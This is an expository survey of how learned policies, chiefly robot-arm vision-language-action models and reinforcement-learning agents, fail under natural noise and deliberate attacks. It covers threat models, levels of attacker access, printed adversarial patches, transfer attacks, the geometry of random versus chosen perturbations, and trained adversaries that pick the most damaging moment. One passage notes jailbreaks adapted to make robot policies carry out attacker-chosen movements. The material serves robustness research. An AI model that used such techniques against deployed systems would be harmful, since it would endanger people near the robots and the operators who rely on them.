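# Robustness of Learned Policies to Natural Perturbations and to Adversaries with Access to the Policy

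## What can disturb or attack a learned policy?

A learned policy is a trained function that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, for tasks such as steering robots, playing games and operating software. A policy is robust to the extent that it keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change. Some changes are natural perturbations, such as noise, blur or altered friction, which arise without regard to the policy's weaknesses. Others are adversarial perturbations, which a person or program chooses to make a particular policy fail. A robot that works well in poor light may still fail in front of a printed pattern that someone designed to make it fail.

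Researchers first studied adversarial perturbations in classifiers, such as spam filters and image recognisers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) extended this work to policies by altering the images given to trained agents in four Atari games. They presented the work as the first to use adversarial inputs against a reinforcement-learning agent after training. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

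### A robot arm and its control loop

A robot arm fixed to a table under a camera might be given the instruction "put the bottle into the pot". *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a task as a loop. At time t the world is in a state sₜ, which includes the bottle's position, weight and surface friction. The policy receives an observation oₜ, made up of two or three colour images and the instruction, rather than the state itself. It then outputs an action aₜ, in practice a short sequence of movements. The world moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and yields a reward rₜ.

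One run of the loop, from the starting position to success or a time limit, is an episode. The return is the total reward that the policy collects over the episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 when the bottle lands in the pot and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.99. Success at step 100 gives a return of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. Success at step 200 gives about 0.13, and failure gives 0. Robot benchmarks mostly leave out the discount and report a success rate, which is the average return when γ equals 1.

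### Five channels

An outside influence can enter this loop through the observations, the instruction, the actions, the physical dynamics or the behaviour of other agents. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest measurements of natural perturbations, from tests of seven publicly released policies on 40 simulated tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of episodes without disturbance and in 40% to 63% with it. To compare disturbances, the team divided each policy's success rate under disturbance by its undisturbed rate. The percentages of "usual success" below are that ratio.

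The observation channel carries the camera images and, for many arms, readings from the arm's own joints. Blocking part of the view did more damage than any other disturbance Chen and colleagues tried. When a shape covered between 10% and 40% of the image, the policies kept on average 33% of their usual success. With random error in the gripper's reported position, they kept 39%. Policies differ widely in how well they tolerate such disturbances. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a similar benchmark, changes to the camera cut the success rate of one policy, Nora, from 87.9% to 4.0%, but that of another, π₀-fast, only from 85.5% to 66.4%.

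An attacker can disrupt a policy through its camera using only a printed sheet of paper. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, printed an optimised pattern 18 cm square and stood it in a real robot arm's workspace, facing the camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls, with 50 trials in each condition. The researchers did not repeat the trials with a harmless picture of the same size, so some of the drop may be due to having any large new object in view.

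Instructions go wrong naturally through typing errors, faulty speech recognition, loose wording and irrelevant content. When Chen and colleagues added one distracting clause to an otherwise unchanged instruction, two of the seven policies kept 0.5% and 1.6% of their usual success, while the other five kept roughly 60% to 73%. Attackers can also manipulate instructions deliberately. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's restrictions, to make a robot policy carry out movements the attacker chose.

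The action channel carries the policy's output to the motors, and a slow network can disturb it without any adversary. When commands arrived five simulation steps late, the seven policies kept between 16% and 45% of their usual success. An adversary can also interfere with this channel. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who manipulates a self-driving car's actuators while the policy itself remains sound. An adversary may also be able to cause delay without touching the hardware. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes energy-latency attacks, which interfere with a model's timely service and require only the ability to send it inputs. Its examples come from image and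 language processing. Whether such attacks would slow a robot enough to matter is an open question, though the results for late commands suggest that a delay of a few steps would be enough.

Physical dynamics cover what happens after the motors move. A bottle may be heavier or more slippery than the ones in the training data. Chen and colleagues varied mass and friction, and at the most extreme setting, which ranged from half to double the normal value, the policies kept 70% of their usual success on average. This was one of the mildest losses in the benchmark. *AdvGrasp* (2025) presents a procedure that deliberately alters an object so that a gripper can no longer lift it or hold it steady. The procedure targets a given grasp rather than a learned policy, so the result shows that physical dynamics can be attacked but not how a policy would respond.

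The last channel is other agents, which for the arm could be a colleague's hand or a second robot at the same table. Xu and colleagues mention a natural case from driving, where surrounding cars may behave in ways absent from training. The deliberate case is an adversarial policy, an agent trained to use its own permitted movements to make the victim (the policy under attack) fail. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots.

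The evidence conflicts on which channel is weakest. Guo and colleagues found that actions were the most fragile. Noise at 2.5% of the permitted range cut the π₀ policy's success to 52.4%, and noise at 5% cut it to zero. In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, policies kept 61% of their usual success when their actions were disturbed, more than when images, instructions or joint readings were disturbed. The choice of disturbances probably explains part of the conflict. Guo's team included sudden spikes and reversed movements, whereas Chen's included occasional dropped commands, which the policies tolerated fairly well. There is no common unit for comparing a misspelt word with a shaky motor, so any ranking of channels holds only for the disturbances and strengths tested.

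### Attack surface and threat model

A system's attack surface is the set of all channels through which an adversary can influence it or learn about it. The arm's attack surface includes the five channels above, as well as sources of information such as a web interface that returns the policy's actions, a downloadable file of its weights, or even a video of the arm at work.

No adversary controls the whole attack surface, so a threat model specifies what a particular adversary wants, knows and can change, and within what limits. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), another work on printed patches, contains an unusually complete threat model. The adversary wants the arm to make a movement the adversary has chosen whenever the patch is visible. They may place one patch in the camera's view, and its area is limited by a perturbation budget, a cap on how much the adversary may change. They may not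 alter the weights, the training data, the robot's state or the instruction. The paper separately considers an adversary who can compute gradients from the policy and one who can only submit images and instructions and observe the resulting actions.

Small differences between threat models can change the result considerably. Wang and colleagues assume an adversary who wants the policy to fail in any way and who sees only the opening frames of an episode before finalizing the patch. In simulation, the arm failed in 59% of episodes when the adversary had seen 10 frames and in 81% when they had seen 30, including any episodes that would have failed without a patch. The permitted changes matter too. Huang and colleagues let their adversary alter any pixel on its way to the policy. Gleave objects that adversaries rarely have such access: other drivers can affect what a car's camera records, but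 they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. The pixel model still fits an intruder who has broken into the camera's software, and testing a policy against a passer-by with a poster gives no evidence about how it would perform against that intruder.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides standard names for most of these attacks. It sorts them by the stage at which they happen, the adversary's goal, and what the adversary controls and knows. The goal may be to disrupt a service, make a model produce wrong outputs, or extract private information. Most of the attacks above are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a deployed model so that it gives wrong outputs. The subject here is the finished policy, so poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training data, the training code or the model before deployment, is a separate problem.

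### Levels of access

An adversary's access to the policy can range from none to complete. An adversary with no access may know only that a camera guides the robot arm, but can still cover the lens or clutter the table. Crude methods have sometimes worked. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation.

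In a transfer attack, the adversary trains or downloads a substitute model similar to the victim, prepares the attack on it, and then uses the attack on the victim. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2017 with substitutes that shared the victim's training algorithm and with substitutes that did not. The attacks were weaker when the adversary knew less, but in most of the games, even attacks prepared on a substitute trained with a different algorithm cut the victim's score significantly. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) apply the same idea to robots, and both describe methods for making a single patch that works against several policies.

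An adversary with query access can submit inputs to the victim itself and see the outputs, but not the weights. For the arm, they would send an image and an instruction and read the proposed movements. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods for attacking image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

White-box access is access to a policy's weights and internal values. It lets an adversary compute gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel to affect the output most. Outsiders can have this access when a policy is public, and all seven policies in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues are public.

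Papers often use "black-box" and "grey-box" instead of these levels, and use them inconsistently. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, noted this inconsistency for "black box" and asked authors to specify exactly what access they allow the attacker. The table compares five usages, two of them from computer vision: *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, and *DAFAR* (2021), a proposed defence.

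| Work | Its term | What the adversary has | Level of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Black-box | The simulator, and in one variant the architecture and training algorithm, but not the weights | Transfer |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Black-box | Little or no knowledge, perhaps queries | None or query |
| *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* | Grey-box | A different model on which to prepare the attack | Transfer |
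| *DAFAR* | Grey-box | Knowledge of the undefended model, but not of the defence | White-box, without knowledge of the defence |
| Wang and colleagues | Grey-box | Queries, internal attention maps and gradients | White-box |

The NIST taxonomy is inconsistent about the line between grey-box and white-box access. In one passage, an adversary who knows a model's weights but not its training data counts as grey-box. In another, white-box access means full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, so the same adversary would count as white-box. To compare two attacks, a reader therefore has to check what each adversary could see rather than rely on the labels.

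Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, holds that security should not depend on the design staying secret. A defender who applies it to the arm assumes that the adversary knows the architecture, the training method and any defence in place. *DAFAR* argues instead that a realistic attacker will seldom have all of these details, because companies keep them confidential, and it concentrates on an adversary who does not know that the defence exists.

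That is a fair description of many attackers, and secrecy does make their work harder. But secrecy is a weak basis for a claim of security, because the claim fails as soon as the details leak or someone guesses them. Secrecy is also harder to restore for a policy than for a cipher. A cipher concentrates its secrecy in a key, which the owner can replace within minutes of a leak. The closest equivalent in a learned policy is its weights, and replacing those means training again, quite possibly producing a policy with much the same weaknesses.

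## How much more harmful is a chosen perturbation than a random one?

Random noise typically has to be about 55 times larger than the best-chosen change to alter a classifier's answer on a small colour image stored as 3,072 numbers. This ratio follows from geometry and explains how a policy can cope with heavy noise yet fail under a change too small to see. Nearly all the experiments behind it used image classifiers. The results carry over most directly to policies that pick from a short list of actions, such as the Atari agents that Huang and colleagues attacked, because such a policy in effect classifies its input at each step.

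### Average case and worst case

Let J(π, δ) be the expected return of a policy π when a perturbation δ acts on it. Average-case robustness is the mean of J over perturbations from a stated distribution D. Worst-case robustness is the lowest value of J over a stated set Δ, usually every perturbation within the budget:

A(π) = E[J(π, δ)], where δ follows the distribution D

W(π) = min J(π, δ), over all δ in Δ

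If D only produces members of Δ, W cannot exceed A but can be far lower. Suppose Δ contains a million equally likely perturbations and the policy succeeds under all but one of them. A is 0.999999 and W is 0. A tester who tries 1,000 random perturbations has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure, while an adversary needs only the one perturbation that makes the policy fail.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave the same pair of definitions for classifiers. In its worst-case formula, the adversary applies a single δ to every image. Many attack experiments instead let the adversary pick a new δ for each image, which can lower accuracy but never raise it. If there are two images and two patterns, and each pattern makes the classifier mislabel a different image, accuracy is 50% with a single δ and 0% with a new δ for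 each image. For a robot arm, a single δ resembles a printed pattern that stays in place for every episode, while a new δ for each image resembles an intruder who edits each camera frame separately.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared chosen and random perturbations of the same photographs. A small chosen perturbation changed the predicted class of 94% of images for one standard classifier and 97% for another. The researchers then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these vulnerable images, up to ten times the size of the attack that had worked on it. Only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for the first classifier, and 1.4% for the second, changed class under any of them.

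Other measures fall between the two extremes. Probabilistic robustness, for instance, is the chance that a random perturbation within the budget leaves the answer correct. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) both describe a range of such measures, with the worst case at one end. A good score on one of them doesn't guarantee worst-case robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training with random perturbations improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

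### Random noise near a flat boundary

An image made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A classifier divides this space into one region for each class, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest boundary. An adversary who knows where that boundary is can move the image straight towards it, so a change of length r is enough to reach it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out in *Robustness of classifiers* how much longer a random change has to be.

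Suppose first that the boundary is flat, and let n be the direction at right angles to it, written as a vector of length 1. Moving a distance t in some other direction v, also of length 1, brings the image closer to the boundary by t(v·n), where v·n measures how far the two directions agree. If movement either way along v is allowed, the image reaches the boundary when

t = r / |v·n|

Now let v be random. The squares of its d components add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. If we rotate the axes so that n is one of them, v·n is a single component of v, with a typical size of 1/√d. The required distance is therefore about √d times r, because nearly all of a random movement runs parallel to the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already found the √d factor for linear classifiers, and Fawzi and colleagues extended it to curved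 boundaries and to adversaries with partial control.

The factor describes a scale rather than a threshold. Noise of length √d × r crosses a flat boundary in about 16% of draws, noise half as long in about 2%, and noise twice as long in about 31%. Well below that scale, failures become extraordinarily rare. For noise spread evenly through a ball of radius s around the image, Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of crossing is at most

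½(1 − r²/s²)^(d/2)

With 3,072 dimensions and s five times r, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. No feasible number of random tests would reveal the error, but an adversary could reach it with a change one-fifth the size of the random ones.

The gap depends heavily on d. For a policy that reads only seven joint angles, √d is about 2.6, so on this reasoning testing with random noise would be nearly as informative as testing with an attack of similar size. A camera image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so √d is about 388. Noise tests are therefore most likely to overstate robustness to attacks on camera inputs.

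Many threat models limit the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the perturbation, but a similar factor applies. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that the factor is about 0.8√d for a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights. The adversary changes every pixel by the permitted amount in whichever direction does harm, so the small effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. If the classifier depends on a single pixel, there is nothing to cancel and the adversary's advantage disappears.

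Franceschi and colleagues also considered noise that shifts many pixels together. The factor then depends on how much of the noise lies along n. If the noise is spread evenly over 100 directions that include n, the factor is 10, however many pixels the image has. Fog and dimming change large parts of an image together, so they may come much closer to a damaging direction than independent noise on each pixel does. The √d result compares an attack with independent noise, so it does not apply to natural perturbations in general.

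### Partial control

An adversary rarely needs full control of the image. Fawzi and colleagues considered one who may choose freely within a random subspace of m dimensions, meaning any combination of m randomly chosen patterns. The best available change follows the part of n that lies inside the subspace. The squared length of that part averages m/d, so the shortest successful change has a length of about

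√(d/m) × r

The factor is 1 when m equals d, because the adversary has full control, and √d when m is 1, because only one random direction is available. An adversary who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change √100, or 10, times the minimum, compared with 388 times for random noise in a 224-by-224 image.

To test the formula, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to 1,000 images that would alter the answer of each of four classifiers. For subspaces from a quarter down to a hundredth of the full dimension, the measured factor averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. They also built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, with d about 228 times m. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to see in the photograph, changed the classifier's answer to "pineapple".

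A sticker or printed patch also restricts the adversary to part of the image, but its position is not random. In the flat model, the size of the perturbation needed depends on the share of the classifier's squared sensitivity that falls on the covered pixels. If sensitivity is uniform, a patch over 1% of the view needs a perturbation 10 times as large as an adversary who can change the whole image would need. If the patch covers a region with a quarter of the squared sensitivity, the factor is only 2. This is a rough guide at best, because a patch replaces pixels outright, and the boundary may be far from flat over such large changes.

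### How flat the boundary has to be

Random noise moves an input a long way sideways before bringing it near the boundary, so even a slight curve in the boundary can matter. A surface with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about s²/2R over a sideways distance s. For s = √(d/m) × r, the departure is about (d/m)r²/2R, which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (d/m)r/2.

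The formal condition has the same shape. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side, at its most sharply curved point, without crossing it. Their result for curved boundaries requires

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d)

Here ζ is a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. R must be at least about 500 times r with control of 1% of the dimensions, and more than 15,000 times r with a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions. When the condition holds, the factor stays between roughly 0.9 and 1.45 times √(d/m) for large m. The condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby class, so sharp corners where several boundaries meet do not violate it.

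It is harder to establish whether real networks satisfy the condition. Fawzi and colleagues judged κ too difficult to measure directly in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat away from the corners. The measured factors also agree with the predicted ones, which is better evidence, but those measurements stopped at m = d/100 and did not test the full √d claim for a single random direction.

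### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

One can also use the flat model in reverse, working from how often a classifier fails in noise to an estimate of how close the nearest error is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does this with Gaussian noise, which changes each number in the image independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The classifier gets a proportion μ of the noisy copies wrong.

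If the boundary is flat, the errors fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a plane at distance r. Only the noise along n can carry the image across. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. The chance that it exceeds r is

μ = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for r gives the distance to the nearest error:

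r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the original image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The typical length of the noise in d dimensions is σ√d. In three dimensions this is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error, but in 3,072 dimensions it is 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

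Lowering the error rate increases this distance very slowly. The table keeps σ at 0.1 and the dimension at 3,072.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |

Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. For that distance to reach 5.54, the length of the noise, the error rate would have to fall below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰.

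Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several classifiers of small images and photographs. For each test image, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the prediction. They concluded that a strange boundary isn't needed to explain small adversarial changes, because the nearest errors are about as far away as they would be for a linear model with the same error rate in noise.

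The formula can be quite inaccurate for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When allowed to target any wrong class, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The estimate for one wrong class may therefore be a poor guide to how close another is.

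### Distance from the clean image and from a noisy one

The half-space formula holds exactly only for flat boundaries. A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for errors of any shape, but it concerns a different distance. Let E be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose that a noisy copy of an image falls in E with probability μ, below one half. The inequality then limits the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E:

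median distance ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The right-hand side is the half-space formula again, because no shape with the same error rate keeps noisy copies farther from errors than a half-space does. The probability that a noisy copy lies within a distance t of E is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ). With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

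The error rate in noise determines the distance from the clean image to the nearest error only if something is known about the shape of the decision boundary. A classifier in 3,072 dimensions could be right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.1, it would get about 1% of noisy copies wrong, and a typical noisy copy, at 5.54 from the clean image, would be only about 0.17 from an error. At the other extreme, errors could form a thin spike that almost touches the clean image, and noise would hardly ever land in it.

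Ford and colleagues' warning that a classifier that makes errors in noise will not be secure is therefore proven for noisy inputs but supported only by experiments for clean ones. One exception in their own tests was a classifier of handwritten digits trained against adversarial changes, which became more robust to small perturbations without doing any better in noise. Its boundaries did not fit the model that treats boundaries as flat.

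For a physical robot, the noisy distance may be more relevant, since every camera frame already contains noise. To exploit it fully, an adversary would have to see the noise in a frame before choosing the perturbation. An intruder in the camera's software could do that, but someone who puts up a poster has to choose its pattern before the noise occurs.

Ford and colleagues found that five classifiers were already close to the theoretical limit on the distance from noisy images to the nearest error. A designer would have to reduce the error rate to increase this distance further. Randomised smoothing, which derives guarantees from a classifier's answers on noisy copies of an input, uses closely related mathematics.

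### Where the geometry stops

More recent measurements confirm that real boundaries curve. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that sort small images into ten classes. For each of 100 images, they found the shortest change that altered the answer, then the shortest at right angles to all the earlier ones, for up to 50 changes. The boundary stayed close throughout, and with an ordinarily trained network even the later changes were hard to notice. Flat boundaries would allow at most nine such changes, one for each other class, because every direction at right angles to the shortest change runs parallel to that boundary and never meets it.

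Paiton and colleagues also found that decision boundaries curve much more along the directions an attack would use than along random ones. This helps reconcile their results with the nearly flat slices reported in 2016, which each included a random direction. The √(d/m) formula can be accurate for random subspaces and still poorly describe the space an adversary searches. Training against adversarial changes made the boundaries flatter and moved them further from the inputs.

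The results of Sutton and colleagues also fit the flat model poorly. On two-class problems built from small photographs, 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times the size of the attack changed the answer for about 41% of vulnerable images. If the boundary were flat and at the distance of the attack, the figure would be at most 0.02% by their own bound. The difference could arise because the boundary is curved or because the attack missed the shortest route to it. An attack about 60% longer than necessary would produce roughly the observed rate. Measured ratios between attacks and noise therefore depend on how good the attack is.

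The √d factor also does not explain why r is so small. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class is far too large. In one standard network, these sets extended in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class, so any image lies close to the set for every class. That network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because this evidence is correlational and the paper's mathematical argument covers only a simplified model with ellipsoids.

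High dimension also does not make robustness impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents a theorem that if data are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, any classifier with some errors has many points close to an error. It treats this as a warning rather than proof that robustness is impossible, since real images probably occupy a much more structured part of the space. Sutton and colleagues show that the gap between random and chosen changes disappears if typical inputs lie almost on the boundary, because random noise then finds errors easily. Such a classifier would be useless in practice, but the example shows that high dimension alone does not make random tests miss errors, and that there must also be some margin between the inputs and the boundary.

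These results are difficult to apply to policies. A robot arm that outputs continuous movements has no decision boundary until someone decides how large a deviation counts as an error. Written instructions change by whole words or characters, so Gaussian noise and straight-line distance have no obvious meaning for them. The results also all concern a single decision. One wrong movement may be harmless if the policy can correct it at the next step, while a series of deviations too small to count as errors individually may still make the arm drop the bottle. An adversary who can act at many steps can choose when to intervene as well as what to change.

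## What more can an adversary do over a whole episode?

An adversary who can act throughout an episode can wait for the step where a mistake does the most harm, and can also push a policy into positions from which it will not recover.

### A false observation of a true state

The standard model of the robot arm's control loop is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step runs as follows:

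1. The world is in a true state s.
2. The adversary picks a false state ν(s) from an allowed set B(s) and shows it to the policy.
3. The policy chooses an action a with probability π(a | ν(s)).
4. The world moves on from s, not from ν(s), and yields a reward.

If a car's satellite positioning can be wrong by up to two metres, B(s) contains every position within two metres of the true one. The adversary picks the reported position that makes the car steer worst, but the car still moves from its true position.

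For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the lowest expected return from state s that any such adversary can cause. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The false state ŝ appears only inside π because it affects only the choice of action. The reward R and the transition probabilities P still depend on the true state s. The objective of a single-decision attack has no γV(s′) term. With this term, a perturbation that does not reduce the policy's immediate reward can still be the adversary's best choice if it leads to a state where later perturbations do more harm.

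If the states are few enough to list, a tester can calculate V exactly by starting with any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge to the true worst case.

### Attacking a policy is a learning problem

To an adversary, a fixed policy is part of the environment. The adversary observes the state s, its action is the state ŝ it shows the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. The probability of moving from s to s′ after showing ŝ is Σₐ π(a | ŝ)P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and ŝ. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is an ordinary Markov decision process. An optimal adversary therefore exists and never needs to randomise, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it.

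The search needs no gradients from the victim, but the adversary must run the policy many times, usually in a simulator, and know the true state and the reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained such adversaries against policies that control four simulated walking or running robots. The table compares average returns over 50 episodes. For each robot, all attacks had the same limit on how much they could change each number in the observation.

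| Robot | Numbers observed | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action at each step | Adversary trained over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |

At each step, the attack in the fifth column looks for the perturbation that changes the policy's action most, without regard to what happens next. The trained adversary did more damage on all four robots. It made HalfCheetah and Ant run backwards, which explains the negative returns. The comparison favours the trained adversary somewhat, because the researchers reported its best result from several training settings. Later attacks such as PA-AD search more efficiently.

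HalfCheetah's observation has 17 numbers, so √d is only about 4. Yet random noise reduced its return by less than a quarter, while the trained adversary eliminated the return entirely. This is probably partly because random noise is redrawn at each step and tends to cancel out over an episode, while an adversary can push in the same direction for hundreds of steps.

A policy can be vulnerable even if it contains no neural network. Zhang and colleagues calculated an exactly optimal policy for a small grid with one target and several traps, then let an adversary shift the reported position by one cell. The agent following this policy repeatedly walked into a trap. The policy's table of actions contained no approximation errors, so a smoother or more accurate network would not have helped.

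### Why there may be no best defence

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step, using only the current observation. Zhang and colleagues showed with a three-state example that this guarantee fails once an adversary controls the observations.

In a simple example, three rooms form a ring, and in each room the policy can stay or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving room 1 and 1 for each step it stays in room 2 or room 3. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The adversary can report any room to the policy as any other. The table gives the worst-case return from each starting room.

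| Policy | From room 1 | From room 2 | From room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave room 1, stay in rooms 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The policy in the top row earns 100 from every room without an adversary and nothing with one. The adversary reports room 1 as room 2 and the other two rooms as room 1, so every action is wrong. A policy that tosses a coin is unaffected because its actions don't depend on its observations.

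No stationary policy is best from every starting room. To be best from rooms 2 and 3, a policy must earn 100 from each, as "always stay" does, so it must stay in those rooms whatever room the adversary reports. It would then also stay in room 1 and earn 0, while the coin toss earns 50 from there. A designer who knows where episodes begin can still choose the best policy for that start, but that policy will do worse from other rooms.

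Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. The largest loss of value is at most α times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. This distance is the most by which the probability of any set of actions can differ. The constant is

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest possible reward, ignoring its sign)

With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802. No return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities differ by less than about 0.5%. The bound supports training a policy to act similarly on similar observations, as Zhang and colleagues did, but it guarantees little for a policy that has to react sharply to small differences.

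Memory can help a policy against a fixed adversary because past observations contain clues to the true state. In the grid with traps, Zhang and colleagues found that a controller with eight memory states earned a nearly perfect return against the adversary that had trapped the memoryless policy. They did not retrain the adversary against the new controller, so the result does not guarantee robustness to an adversary that knows about the memory.

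### Choosing the moment

The robot arm in the earlier example gets the bottle into the pot at step 100, for a return of about 0.37 with γ at 0.99. At most steps, a wrong movement wastes two steps, one for the mistake and one to undo it. But at one step the arm is swinging the bottle past the edge of the table, and a wrong movement drops it on the floor.

If an adversary corrupts ten ordinary actions, the arm succeeds at step 120 and earns 0.30, but it earns 0 if the adversary corrupts only the action at the table's edge. That single error lowers the return more than five times as much as the ten errors combined. Noise that corrupts ten of the 100 planned actions at random would affect the action at the edge in only a tenth of episodes.

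*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) treats attacking an episode as an optimisation problem in which the adversary may attack at most Γ of the L steps, and chooses both the steps and the perturbations to minimise the return. The problem grows exponentially with L, so attackers use shortcuts. The 2017 method attacks when the policy most strongly prefers one action over the others. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes another method that attacks only when the victim's estimated future reward exceeds a threshold.

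A policy's strong preference for one action is an imperfect sign that the choice matters. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a method that predicts the consequences of each option before choosing when to attack. In Atari games, it needed to attack one or two steps, while the 2017 method needed five or six for a similar effect. In TORCS, a driving simulator, it needed one step instead of about 80. *ANNIE* (2025) applied selective timing to robot arms, with an adaptive attack alongside attacks at every frame or at fixed intervals.

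Which decisions the adversary attacks matters even when the number of them is fixed. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, May 2026) studied an adversary who removes legal moves before the victim chooses. The main test used Leduc poker, a two-round game with six cards and up to three moves per turn. The adversary learned which move to remove in each information state, which is the combination of cards and bets that a player can see. A control removed moves at random in the same number of states, about 65. The victim averaged −2.32 per hand with learned removal, −1.03 with random removal, and 0.05 with all its moves available.

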